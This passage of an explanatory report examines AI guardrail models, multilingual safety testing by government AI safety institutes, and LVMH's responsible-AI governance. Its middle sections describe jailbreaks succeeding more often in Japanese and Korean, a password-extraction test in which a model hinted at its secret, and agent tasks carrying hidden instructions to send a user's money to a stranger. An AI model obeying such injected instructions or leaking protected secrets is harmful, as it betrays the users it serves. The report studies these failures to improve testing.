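Under the charity's policy, the chain of thought should establish that an embassy is part of the home authorities and that the answer tells the user to contact one. The model should then return 1, and the charity's software can block the answer or send it to a caseworker. The insurer's policy requires the advice to contact an embassy.

Neither organisation is being careless. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* uses advice to contact an embassy as an example of harm that a generic policy misses, because doing so can expose a political refugee to persecution, arrest or deportation. If a central developer wrote one rule for both organisations without knowing who the users were, the rule would fail one of them.

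A guard model has to learn to follow the policy it is given, even when that policy conflicts with what it learned earlier. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a guard for AI agents trained partly on pairs of examples in which the agent's recorded actions are identical but the permissions differ. The correct verdict therefore depends on the policy, and a model that has only memorised which actions look dangerous will get one example in each pair wrong.

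### How accurately the models follow a policy

In OpenAI's most demanding test, the model receives several policies at once and has to classify a text correctly under all of them. According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard, with about 120 billion parameters, did this for 46.3% of texts, the smaller one, with about 20 billion, for 43.6%, and Safety Reasoner for 52.2%. The general-purpose models that OpenAI trained further to make gpt-oss-safeguard scored about 32%, so the extra training helped.

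The results look better on simpler tests. Both versions had F1 scores of 82.9 on OpenAI's own moderation dataset from 2022, and on ToxicChat the larger version scored 79.3 and the smaller one 79.9. However, OpenAI used its internal policies for the first test and a prompt adapted from them for the second, so the scores are little help in predicting how well either version would apply a charity's unusual policy.

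*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on policies that their suppliers had not written. The team, from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, built 1,000 conversations and paired each with policies of increasing difficulty. The model had to list every rule that a conversation broke, typically about six. When each rule could be judged separately, the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard got the whole list right in 38.6% of cases. When the team added exceptions and conditions, this fell to 2.0%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a much more powerful general model, fell from 54.0% to 35.3%.

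Such rules are common in practice. The charity might allow embassy contact for users who fled a gang rather than their government. Even one such exception makes the model's task harder. Zhang and colleagues found that models often apply an exception because one phrase resembles its condition, without checking the rest of the conversation. They also found that GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a negated statement as if the chatbot had endorsed it. The charity would therefore be sensible to include a sentence such as "do not go to your embassy" as an example in its policy.

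The larger gpt-oss-safeguard's score on policies with exceptions rose from 2.0% to 42.3% when it was asked about one rule at a time, with only the related rules attached. This takes more computation, because those policies had about 29 rules each and every rule needed a separate run. The scores understate how well the model would work for a deployer who only wants to know whether to block a message, because one wrong rule in a list of six counts as a failure. Language models wrote both the conversations and the policies, and experts checked only a sample.

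OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model may be too slow and expensive to run on everything. To deal with the second problem, OpenAI itself uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the texts that Safety Reasoner should examine. A Taiwanese deployer copying this arrangement would have to choose the small classifier carefully. If it put Llama Guard 3 in front, 58 of the 133 harmful prompts in Chu and colleagues' test would never reach the model that applies the policy.

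OpenAI also warns that the chain of thought can contain invented material, including rules that are not in the policy. The deployer can read the chain of thought, but it does not prove that the model applied the right rule.

### Who has taken it up

OpenAI names ROOST, the online discussion service Discord, and the companies SafetyKit and Tomoro as early testers. Mozilla.ai supports the model in any-guardrail, its software for switching between guard models, and the documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes how the deployer's policy becomes the model's standing instructions. Microsoft's Azure catalogue lists the smaller version. This evidence shows that deployers can obtain the model and that some organisations have tried it, but not that any of them relies on it to protect the public.

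Deployers who do adopt the model must run it on infrastructure they control, because OpenAI does not offer it through its paid service. The larger version needs an H100, an expensive data-centre chip. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* stresses that nobody can withdraw the model. That is an advantage over Perspective, which Jigsaw is closing, and over the OpenAI embeddings behind LionGuard 2.

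### Policies in African languages

OpenAI tested the model in 14 languages, but only on general-knowledge exam questions. OpenAI says this does not directly measure how well the model classifies text under a policy. On the exam, the larger version at the highest effort setting scored 85.3% in Spanish but only 60.2% in Yoruba.

Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, did test classification, in ten African languages. They began with questions written by 155 African experts, among them health workers, lawyers and religious leaders. GPT-5 turned each question into a short policy, and other language models wrote one conversation that obeyed it and one that broke it. These are the F1 scores:

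| Model | Policy and conversation in English | English policy, African-language conversation | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |

Both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard did far better than Llama Guard 3, which applies its own fixed categories. But translating the policy into the users' language lowered their scores, drastically for the larger version. If half the conversations broke the policy, as the design implies, a filter that flagged everything would score about 67. On this evidence, a local team that writes its rules in its own language would do better to give the model an English version.

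Translation quality may partly explain the lower scores with translated policies. Abdullahi and colleagues used Google Translate, discarded pairs that scored poorly on an automatic check, and had native speakers review samples in four of the ten languages. A carefully written Yoruba policy might work better than a machine-translated one. General-purpose models given the same policies did about as well as gpt-oss-safeguard, so a deployer does not necessarily need a specialised guard. Meta's Llama 3.3, for example, scored 87.6 with English policies and 76.5 with translated ones.

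### Mozilla.ai's asylum tests in English and Farsi

Mozilla.ai tested other policy-reading guards on questions that asylum seekers or the officials who interview them might ask a chatbot. According to *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026), the project began with native speakers from Respond Crisis Translation, who scored chatbots' answers to 120 pairs of scenarios across English, Farsi, Arabic, Sorani Kurdish and Pashto. The project then turned the recurring faults, such as unsafe referrals and stereotyped assumptions, into written policies in English and Farsi.

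The underlying study used 30 scenarios in English and the same 30 in Farsi. Three chatbot models answered all 60, giving 180 answers, and three guards judged each answer once under the English policy and once under the Farsi one. The policies meant the same thing, so the verdicts should have matched. For the guards that gave scores on five-point scales, the study counted differences of two points or more.

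| Guard | Form of the verdict | Answers whose verdict changed with the policy's language (of 180) |
|---|---|---|
| FlowJudge | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 nano, through Mozilla.ai's any-llm software | Pass or fail | 27, on average over three runs |
| Glider | 0 to 4 | 78 |

FlowJudge's consistency is less impressive because it gave nearly everything a high score, which would make any guard consistent across languages. It gave one chatbot's Farsi answers an average of 4.7, while a Farsi-speaking member of the team gave them 3.55. Glider, by contrast, scored answers well below the human ratings, though it came closer to them with the English policy.

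The guards' judgements also relied on invented details. Glider criticised one answer for misusing names that did not appear in it, and treated another user as Syrian though the user had mentioned no nationality. This was more common when the policy or the conversation was in Farsi. GPT-5 nano sometimes confused the question with the answer. For example, when a user asked about resisting a Croatian demand to unlock a phone and mentioned buying a new one, the guard rejected the answer for describing ways to evade the authorities.

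The study has weaknesses. One author supplied all the human ratings, and the team ran Glider and FlowJudge only once. Some of Glider's 78 changes may therefore be random variation that would also have appeared between two runs of the English policy. The study did not include gpt-oss-safeguard, but Abdullahi and colleagues' results suggest that that model is also sensitive to the language of a policy.

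A text-only guard also cannot check facts. FlowJudge rated an answer about the deadline for an asylum appeal in Italy fully compliant, although the chatbots' answers differed on whether the deadline was about 15 or 30 days. In June 2026, 35 participants at a conference in Montreal compared guards with and without tools such as web search. Pakzad reports that 90% of verdicts agreed. This is partly because some guards with tools did not search, so it may not mean that searching rarely matters. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 used its tools about four times per run, while GPT-5 nano used them once in every five runs.

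### Data and engineers, or people who can write rules

Training TWGuard took little computing power, but judging the prompts took more effort. Annotators judged about 5,600 prompts, including machine-written ones, and at least two people judged each of the 2,939 originals. They had to recognise Hokkien puns and understand which questions were insults. The team also needed engineers who could retrain a model and notice if it got worse. TWGuard is fast and cheap to run, but changing its rules requires retraining it.

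A deployer that writes a policy avoids the training and can change a rule in minutes. But someone has to know that an embassy is dangerous for a refugee, and then write this precisely enough for a model to apply it. Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, explain why this is hard. A guard can check whether an answer cites the regulation it applies, but a person or another model must break "complies with all relevant regulations" into smaller questions before a guard can usefully check it. The guard will not check anything those questions omit. Pitis and colleagues estimate that New York City's MyCity chatbot was subject to more than 2,000 rules.

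Using a written policy instead of retraining also saves less data collection than it appears to. The deployer still needs labelled local messages to check whether the model's verdicts are right. About a thousand labelled prompts were enough to retrain Llama Guard 3 for Taiwan, so an organisation with enough messages to test its policy properly may have nearly enough to train a classifier.

The better choice depends on why the supplied model fails. If it does not recognise local slang, as in Taiwan, a better policy may not help much, though the deployer could include some of the slang as examples. If the model follows the language but applies the wrong rules, as with the embassy, writing a policy is cheaper and easier to revise. An asylum charity whose users write in Farsi has both problems, and none of the current models solves both.

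### Who should define harm

Deployers who write their own policies can write lax ones. A company that earns money from heated arguments could define harassment so narrowly that the guard flags almost nothing. Its records would still show a working safety tool. This resembles the ceremonial adoption that Kostova and Roth describe, except that the tool would be applying its instructions perfectly. OpenAI leaves deployers free to decide how to use the model's conclusions, "if at all". ROOST presents the freedom not to adopt OpenAI's standards as an advantage, but it also allows an organisation to have no standards.

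The reply is that a central developer does not know enough to write everyone's rules. Meta's model missed Taiwanese insults phrased as questions, and Alibaba's treated Taiwanese political discussion as a threat. Alibaba's mistake is arguably worse, because it restricts legitimate speech and people in Taiwan had no say in the rule behind it. Abdullahi and colleagues want regions to have some sovereignty over what counts as acceptable, and the results from Taiwan support that view.

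However, local control does not settle which local people decide what is unsafe. TWGuard's annotators labelled a crudely worded question about how to have sex with a woman as unsafe, and other Taiwanese people might disagree. A government could write a policy that flags every favourable mention of same-sex marriage, and gpt-oss-safeguard would have no built-in basis for rejecting it. In *UbuntuGuard*, African experts wrote the questions but GPT-5 wrote the rules, so an American model helped define the standards even in a project devoted to local ones.

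In March 2026, OpenAI published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). They cover topics such as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals, and developers can use them directly with gpt-oss-safeguard. This helps deployers who lack the expertise to write their own policy, but a deployer who wants lax rules can ignore them.

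A head office could go further and impose a minimum policy while letting regional teams add their own rules, such as one about embassies. AWS's guardrails allow this. It would prevent the laxest policies, but it works only if the minimum is short and covers harms on which nearly everyone agrees, because regional teams could not remove a rule that wrongly flags discussion of their own president.

Outsiders can check a written policy more easily than a trained classifier. They can read the policy and see if it defines harassment narrowly, whereas laxity in a classifier is hidden among thousands of labels. This advantage is lost if the deployer keeps the policy private, and gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't require deployers to publish it. An auditor without access to the policy could still submit plainly harmful messages and count how many the guard lets through.

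## A shared safety test run by government institutes in ten languages

An auditor testing how a chatbot responds to harmful messages needs a good set of messages and a reliable way to judge the answers. Few organisations have either in Kiswahili or Telugu. Some AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that study and test advanced AI models, have tried to fill this gap by sharing the work.

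*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine members of a network formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested two language models in ten languages. Singapore's institute led the exercise, and the other participants were from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They first published their report in June 2025.

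### How the institutes divided the work

The institutes first chose 699 English prompts from three existing test suites. They took 400 from a suite by MLCommons, an industry consortium, 251 from one by Meta, and 48 from one by Japan's National Institute of Informatics.

| Harm category | Prompts in a full set |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaking (tricking a model into breaking its rules) | 251 |
| Privacy | 148 |
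| Intellectual property violations | 100 |
| Violent crime | 100 |
| Non-violent crime | 100 |

The national teams then translated the prompts, using both people and software, and native speakers checked the results. Canada's team translated only 148 of the prompts into Cantonese and 248 into Farsi. Vij and colleagues report over 6,000 new translations, which would be correct for nine full sets, but with these two partial sets the total could be at most about 5,300.

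The teams made few cultural adjustments. The shared guidelines told translators to leave personal names alone, so a Farsi prompt could contain an English name in Latin script, which runs in the opposite direction. Vij and colleagues acknowledge that each prompt would ideally be rewritten for each culture. Local law can also make a prompt unsuitable. One prompt asked for help misusing T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", but the poem's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, and the Canadian team was judging answers under Canadian law.

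Singapore's institute ran the prompts in all ten languages on Moonshot, an open-source testing toolkit from Singapore. Japan and Australia also ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin. A third language model, the judge, classified each answer as acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm, and separately recorded whether it was a refusal. People in the national teams then checked the judge's classifications and replaced those they disagreed with.

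This arrangement suited teams with different abilities. Kenya's team needed people who could judge answers in Kiswahili but did not have to run the models itself. Checking was limited in some languages. Farsi and Telugu each had only one reviewer for all the answers. Korea had four reviewers, who often disagreed.

### When "forge" becomes "copy"

One English prompt used the word "forge" in a request for a model to forge handwriting. The Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy" and does not suggest a crime. Vij and colleagues report that the change in wording affected the model's response.

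Suppose the model refuses the English request but explains in Malay how to copy someone's handwriting. An annotator who judges by the English prompt will mark the Malay answer as unacceptable, and the model will look less safe in Malay than in English. An annotator who judges by the Malay prompt will probably accept the answer, since a calligraphy student might ask the same thing. The model then passes even though the Malay prompt didn't test for forgery. In both cases, the institutes do not learn whether the model would help a Malay speaker forge a signature.

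A translator could have used *memalsukan*, "to falsify". Singapore's team suggests agreeing on a list of verbs and nouns before future exercises, so that each word has the right tone in every language.

In over 80% of cases where an answer was judged acceptable in one language but not in the other, the cause was a real difference between the English and non-English answers rather than a difference between annotators. This is one of the report's more encouraging findings, but mistranslated prompts also produce different answers, so the figure cannot show how many of the differences came from the models' safeguards.

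### How much safer the models were in English

On average, annotators accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly lower than English, and none by more than about 10 to 15 percentage points.

The gap was much larger for jailbreaking. According to Japan's team, jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the rates were 33% and 23%. Korea's team examined 127 cases in which a jailbreak worked in either Korean or English but not both. It worked in Korean in 98 of them and in English in 29. If the models were equally well protected in both languages, the split should be roughly even.

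The models were sometimes less safe in English than in other languages. On privacy, the two models scored about 8 and 14 points lower in English than in their best other language. On average, French scores were within about one point of English scores, but English scored 8 to 10 points higher on jailbreaking and French scored 6 to 8 points higher on the Japanese institute's questions about private information.

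Small gaps deserve little weight, because the results come from a single run with few prompts per category. A rough margin of error for a percentage is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of acceptable answers and n is the number of prompts. With 100 prompts and 85% acceptable answers, the margin is 7 percentage points either way. The 37-point gap between Japanese and English is far too large for this margin to explain.

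The models also often replied in the wrong language. One answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. An annotator could accept such an answer as safe even though someone who reads only Telugu could not use it. Other answers were acceptable only because the model had misunderstood the prompt. In one French jailbreak, the prompt told a model not to discuss space travel and then asked it to decode a question about the first crewed moon landing. The model passed because it wrongly decoded the question as one about the largest country in the world. A model that gets better at a language may lose this accidental protection.

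Deployers cannot use the results to choose between the two models, because Vij and colleagues do not reveal which model received which scores. This matters most in Kiswahili, where Kenya's team helped to measure a safety difference of up to 31 points between the models. A Kenyan agency could rerun the public prompts, but it would need an engineer and its own annotators. The anonymity is understandable, because the institutes wanted to improve testing methods rather than rank products.

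### How often the automatic judge was wrong

The judge disagreed with the human annotators more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages:

| Language | Disagreement between judge and people |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

These rates do not show which way the judge erred. Japan's team published fuller counts for the MLCommons prompts, from which one can calculate how many bad answers the judge caught:

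| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers checked | 400 | 400 |
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, caught by the judge | 41 (51%) | 11 (37%) |
| Acceptable answers that the judge rejected | 0 | 0 |
| Share acceptable according to people | 79.8% | 92.5% |
| Share acceptable according to the judge | 89.8% | 97.3% |

Japan's team considers the judge promising as a screening tool because it never rejected an answer that people accepted. But an agency that had people read only the answers the judge rejected would have missed about half of Model 1's unacceptable answers and nearly two-thirds of Model 2's, because the judge had accepted them.

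The judge was most often misled by warnings, accepting answers in which a model said that something was illegal and then explained how to do it. In French, a model told to keep the password "Delta012" secret replied that it could not reveal the password but could remind the user that it was not "Delta012", and the judge wrongly concluded that the secret was safe.

Differences in politeness also made refusals harder for the judge to recognise. Farsi speakers may find an outright refusal rude, and in Farsi the models tended to explain themselves before declining. The judge usually recognised a refusal only if it came at the start of the response, where it generally comes in English.

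The true disagreement may be larger than these figures, because annotators could see the judge's verdicts before giving their own. Korean reviewers sometimes changed their minds after reading the judge's view. The annotation rules may also have hidden some errors. They required the Cantonese annotator to accept an answer that gave a warning and then useful details for making a fake video of a public figure, even though the annotator had doubts about the rule. Cantonese was among the languages with little disagreement, perhaps partly because people and the judge applied the same lenient rule.

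### A second exercise, with agents

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same participants then tested agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and banking software. Some tasks were plainly criminal. Others were innocent, but the agent would come across a hidden instruction while doing them, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. Kenya's team wrote ten of the fraud tasks, so here it helped decide what the test contained as well as translating it.

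The average pass rates were only about 46% and 23%. English had an advantage with one model but not the other, and no language was consistently safest. The scores measure more than safety, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or could not complete it. In English, about 30% of innocent tasks failed for technical reasons. Attempts that annotators could not assess also stayed in the total, which lowered the pass rates further.

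Automatic scoring was less reliable for agents than for chatbots. One automatic judge disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one case, the judges treated an order to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Seah and colleagues caution against directly comparing these results with the first exercise, since the models and tasks were different. Singapore had also moved the judges' verdicts off the annotators' main sheet, so some of the increase in disagreement may have come from annotators being less influenced by those verdicts.

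### Inspect, and what it means to adopt a test

The UK institute led the second part of the exercise, on cybersecurity. It also maintains Inspect, an open-source framework for testing AI models. A test in Inspect combines a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to attempt them and a method of scoring the results. Inspect uses standard concepts, such as messages and tool calls, to describe what different models do, which makes it easier to run one test on models from several suppliers.

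There is some evidence that other governments have worked with Inspect. The EU's AI Office and Australia's team ran the cybersecurity tests alongside the UK institute, which suggested code for converting the models' output into Inspect's concepts. However, this was a joint project led by the UK, so it does not show whether the EU or Australia uses Inspect for its own work.

Institutes that use Inspect can still choose which tests to run, and need not adopt British ones. The cybersecurity teams used two test suites that academics had created, Cybench and Intercode, and their version of Cybench came from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An institute could also run the multilingual prompts from Moonshot in Inspect.

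The cybersecurity teams varied the models' instructions, tools and randomness settings, but the choice of test suite affected the success rate most. Both models succeeded much less often on Cybench than on Intercode. Two governments could therefore both run Inspect with different test suites and reach opposite conclusions about whether a model is dangerous.

A government accepts a test more fully when it lets the result decide something, such as whether an agency may launch a chatbot. The joint exercises provide no evidence of this, because the institutes were trying out methods and treated the scores as secondary. The institutes also disagreed on some points. France's team rewrote the judge's instructions for its own trial, and France and Australia both proposed additional measures. Download counts for Inspect or Moonshot would show how many people have the software, but not whose tests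 they trust.

### Who is missing, and which systems nobody examines

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) criticises the network for having only two Global South members, Kenya and Singapore, out of eleven. Even this count is generous, because Singapore is a rich country and qualifies only by geography. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) makes the broader complaint that international AI frameworks are gaining influence while leaving out most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

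Galdon Clavell and Magaard's more serious criticism is that none of the institutes has a mandate to examine systems already in use. They say the institutes were designed to study only the most advanced models and dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and election interference. This description is too narrow, because the joint exercises also covered privacy, piracy and fraud, and did so in Kiswahili and Telugu. But the institutes tested models in an artificial setting, and neither joint exercise examined a system that was making decisions about real people. GovTech's Litmus at least tests an agency's whole chatbot.

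An audit by Galdon Clavell and Magaard's own organisation, Eticas, found problems that no set of chatbot prompts would have uncovered. Eticas examined a system that scored 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for risk. The system's developers reported a score of 0.94 out of 1 for how well it ranked children. But at the threshold officials used, it missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although its training data included nobody of that age. The institution that commissioned the audit never published it.

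The aims stated in the institutes' reports suggest a reply to this criticism. Vij and colleagues write that the institutes want to improve the science of testing and work towards common best practices for advanced AI, and that the test results "are not the primary focus". On this view, it is unfair to blame a body that develops measuring methods for not inspecting a welfare office, which is a job for regulators. Better methods could also help those regulators, since an inspector who knows that an automatic judge misses half the bad answers in Japanese will not rely on it alone.

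This answers the complaint about the institutes but not the larger one. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that rich countries have other layers of scrutiny beneath the institutes, while most of the Global South has none. They found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments there in a decade, compared with 234 known public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. They want development banks and foundations to make independent evaluation a condition of funding. They have an interest in this, since Eticas does such evaluations and Galdon Clavell heads an association of algorithmic auditors. Still, the proposal has merit because it would give somebody both the money and a reason to evaluate these systems.

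### What happens to a safety test after publication

People who build safety tests often don't know whether anyone uses them. Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five test makers between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026). One had put a test online and presented it at a conference, but never found out whether any model developer or start-up had adopted it. The interviewees who worked in industry assessed their own companies' products using attacks by their own testers, records of what users did, and users' complaints, rather than relying on published tests.

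Only one of the five regularly updated his test. The others had not changed theirs since publication and had no plans to. They cited the cost and the lack of any reward, and one had dropped his plans to maintain his test because he got no feedback. When nobody seems to use a test, it may be left to go out of date, which gives people a good reason not to use it.

Five people, recruited mostly through the researchers' own contacts, cannot represent the whole field, but their experience is plausible, and the joint exercises face the same difficulties. The multilingual prompts are public on Moonshot, so any agency can use them. However, the maker who updates his test told Li and colleagues that a prompt is valid only until its author shares it, because developers' training data will soon include it. He gives each of his tests an estimated expiry date.

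Li and colleagues propose that standards bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology collect feedback for the makers of tests. The safety institutes could do this too. Their annotators have already gathered some feedback, such as that the Malay prompt about handwriting needs a different verb and that a prompt about "The Waste Land" no longer works in Canada.

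## LVMH's AI charter in more than fifty business units

Unlike the safety institutes, which can only offer their tests to other organisations, a head office can give its subsidiaries orders. The head office of LVMH, the French luxury group that owns Louis Vuitton, Dior and Sephora, issued a responsible AI charter that formally applied to every subsidiary. Each subsidiary then had to work out for itself how to comply.

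Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, examined how LVMH's business units were taking up the group's AI charter. Four of the nine authors worked at Stanford University and the other five at LVMH. Their assessment ran from June 2024 to May 2025.

### A charter without a compliance check

LVMH's subsidiaries, which it calls Maisons (houses), make handbags, champagne and perfume, and run shops and hotels. LVMH counts 75 Maisons, while Jafari Meimandi and colleagues count more than 50 business units. Each unit has its own data infrastructure, develops AI systems in its own way and decides which to use.

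The units still share a lot of technology. More than half of the AI systems they used had been developed jointly with the group. LeMagIT's *Comment LVMH déploie l’IA à l’échelle* reports that Axel de Goursac, then the group's head of data science, explained the process in 2023. His team took algorithms from the Maisons most advanced in AI, made them modular and packaged them for the others. A Maison could then connect a package to its own data and adapt it in weeks instead of months. One package was a product recommender, which the group built because luxury customers differ from other shoppers in how often they buy and how much they spend.

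The charter set out principles such as explainability, fairness and privacy. The business units were responsible for turning these into working procedures, but in 2024 LVMH was still developing a central way to check that they did. A unit could therefore have ignored the charter for some time before head office found out.

### How the assessment worked

LVMH's staff chose which AI systems to examine, giving priority to algorithms that were widely used or high-risk, especially those that dealt with customers or informed important decisions. Examples include product recommendation, sales forecasting and audience targeting (choosing who will see an advertisement). The team worked in waves, each covering a set of algorithms from selected units.

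For every system, the team looked at nine dimensions:

- reliability
- privacy and data governance
- diversity and fairness
- transparency
- human interaction
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability
- compliance and lawfulness
- leadership, principles and culture

LVMH's definitions of these terms were still changing, so two people who both called a system "transparent" may have meant different things.

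The team interviewed lawyers and AI governance staff at head office, and data scientists, product owners and project leads in the business units. Questions included whether customers could refuse to have their data used for training a model, and who was responsible for data privacy. At first, people received the questions in advance and answered them in an interview. Midway through, the team began asking for written answers first and used interviews to clarify them. This let more people in more places take part, though it also gave them time to describe the official procedure instead of what usually happens. *Translating Centralized AI Principles Into Localized Practice* (2026), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports more than 50 interviews, in person and in writing.

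To check what people told them, the team read policies, project documents and descriptions of how units developed AI. They also asked for a model card for each major AI system. This short, standard document explains what a model is for, how its developers tested it and where it might fail. In the team's template, developers describe the data behind the model, the uses it is unsuited to, the reasons for any decision threshold and the people it could harm. If they cannot determine a risk, they are supposed to record that they considered it. In a card for a recommender, developers might warn that they had tested it only on people who shop online.

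The team had no direct access to data or code and did not measure any model's accuracy or fairness. Its findings therefore concern the safeguards that people described or documented, and do not show whether LVMH's algorithms treated customers fairly.

### What the team found

The units followed the group's guidance to very different degrees. Much of it was advisory, with too little detail to act on and no means of enforcement. Its influence depended heavily on personal relationships within the company and on whether a unit had a local champion of responsible AI, a role similar to Cohen and Levinthal's gatekeeper. A unit that relies on one champion may lose its safeguards when that person changes jobs.

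Teams also had trouble turning principles into procedures, although the group had given them tools for explaining a model's output, assessing its fairness and measuring its environmental impact. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues report that questions such as "Which RAI [responsible AI] metrics matter for this use case?" often went unanswered. Some units evaluated models for fairness as well as performance, while others looked only at performance. The quality of documentation also varied with a team's expertise and resources, and with how important or risky the team thought the system was.

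The teams had good reason to be unsure. A fair recommender could give men and women equally useful suggestions, or it could avoid steering customers towards cheaper products because of where they live. These definitions require different tests, and a charter that only names fairness as a principle leaves the choice open.

Practice also varied by region and function. Countries have different expectations about consent and disclosure, and units did not always adjust customer systems to local norms consistently. Not all units tested for fairness or compared results across demographic groups. Teams working on marketing, forecasting and customer service made different assumptions about how much risk was acceptable. Some of this variation is sensible, since a forecast of handbag sales can do less harm to a customer than a profile of that customer. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues accept that some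 variation is legitimate, but they give no rule for distinguishing it from neglect.

Finally, accountability was unclear. Strategy, risk, legal and engineering staff shared oversight of AI, and there was often no single route for raising concerns about a high-risk project. If something went wrong after launch, a unit might deal with it without telling anyone else. This is a serious weakness in a group that shares so many systems, because a fault in one Maison's recommender may also be present in the others'. Units that had explicitly assigned responsibility for documentation, review and monitoring appeared to be more consistent.

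Jafari Meimandi and colleagues give no figures for any of these findings, such as how many units tested for fairness or completed a model card, or how many incidents went unreported. They also name no unit, country or incident, and they often write about "organizations" in general. For example, they support a statement that some organisations are trying out self-assessment by citing a paper on universities' readiness to use AI. This sometimes makes it hard to tell what they saw at LVMH and what they took from other research.

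### The three layers of ARGO

In response, the team proposed the Adaptive RAI Governance framework, or ARGO, which divides the work between head office and the units. The bottom layer is a shared foundation of minimum standards that head office sets for everyone, including a charter, documentation templates, basic legal guidance, a checklist for spotting high-risk uses and a definition of who is responsible for what.

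Stanford HAI gives more concrete examples of what head office could require. Head office could make every unit follow the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, even where local law requires less. It could also require a written statement of each AI system's purpose, human review of AI decisions that affect customers, and quarterly bias audits of recommender systems.

The middle layer is made up of central advisers and tools. A group team provides training, libraries of fairness measures and standard incident logs. It tries out its own guidelines on the group's AI systems to give units a working example to copy, and units report back on what does not suit them. The team also builds tools into the platforms that developers already use. This is a good idea, because the assessment found that people were more likely to apply tools provided this way. GovTech in Singapore does the same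 when it supplies its filters together with approved models.

At the top, the units apply the tools to their own circumstances, monitor their models, carry out internal reviews and report incidents.

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues prefer this arrangement to having one ethics board review every project, which they think would cause bottlenecks, and to leaving everything to the units, which produces uneven safeguards. They advise head offices to "prioritize visibility over control", which means knowing where the group uses AI, who evaluates it and how, without closely directing the work.

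The framework is weakest on enforcement. The team found that the existing guidance often had no means of enforcement, yet ARGO does not specify what happens to a unit that ignores the minimum standards. The units review themselves and decide what to report. A reluctant unit could fill in every template, report no incidents and appear fully compliant, which would be ceremonial adoption in Kostova and Roth's sense. To prevent this, head office would need at least the right to inspect a sample of systems and suspend any that failed.

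### An illustration: one recommender in two countries

The following example is an illustration and does not come from the study. A perfume Maison uses the group's recommender on its websites in France and in a second country, where privacy law is weaker. Under ARGO, the two local teams might divide the work with head office like this:

| Task | Head office's part | Team in France | Team in the second country |
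|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Makes the GDPR the minimum everywhere | Follows the GDPR, as the law requires | Follows the GDPR, though local law asks for less |
| Model card | Supplies the template | Records five years of purchases as training data | Records one year of purchases, few of them by men |
| Bias audit | Requires one every quarter and supplies the software | Compares men with women | Compares men with women, and residents with tourists |
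| Incidents | Collects reports and warns other Maisons | Has nothing to report | Reports that the recommender works badly for men |

Suppose women in both countries click on 12% of the products they are shown, while men click on 11% in France but only 4% in the second country. The local team reads the recommender's model card, sees that the training data included very few purchases by men, and reports the problem. Other Maisons that use the same package can then check their own figures for the same gap.

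ARGO also leaves much undecided in this example. Head office requires an audit, but nobody has said how large a gap is acceptable, so the team in the second country could record a difference of eight percentage points and carry on. Clicks may also be the wrong measure, because men buying a gift may ignore suggestions based on their own past purchases.

The charter's principles of privacy and fairness can also conflict. To protect privacy, a unit should collect no more personal data than it needs, but it cannot check whether a system treats men and women differently without knowing customers' gender. If each local team decides how to balance the two, the group will have several policies on the same question. The rule about human review needs interpreting too. An adviser in a shop can consider a suggestion before mentioning it to a customer, but nobody can approve each recommendation on a busy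 website. Head office would have to decide whether a recommendation counts as a decision that needs review.

### Which rules head office should set

The case for local discretion is strongest where a decision depends on local knowledge. A hotel and a watchmaker have different customers and collect different data about them, and their staff are more likely to know which groups a model might treat badly.

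Central rules make more sense where one unit's mistake can affect the others. Units that share an algorithm should have to report its faults, because no single unit can see whether a problem is widespread. A damaging story about one unit's use of customer data could also hurt the rest of the group. It therefore seems better to set group-wide minimum rules for reporting and basic documentation than for the choice of fairness measure, although head office could reasonably require each unit to explain its choice.

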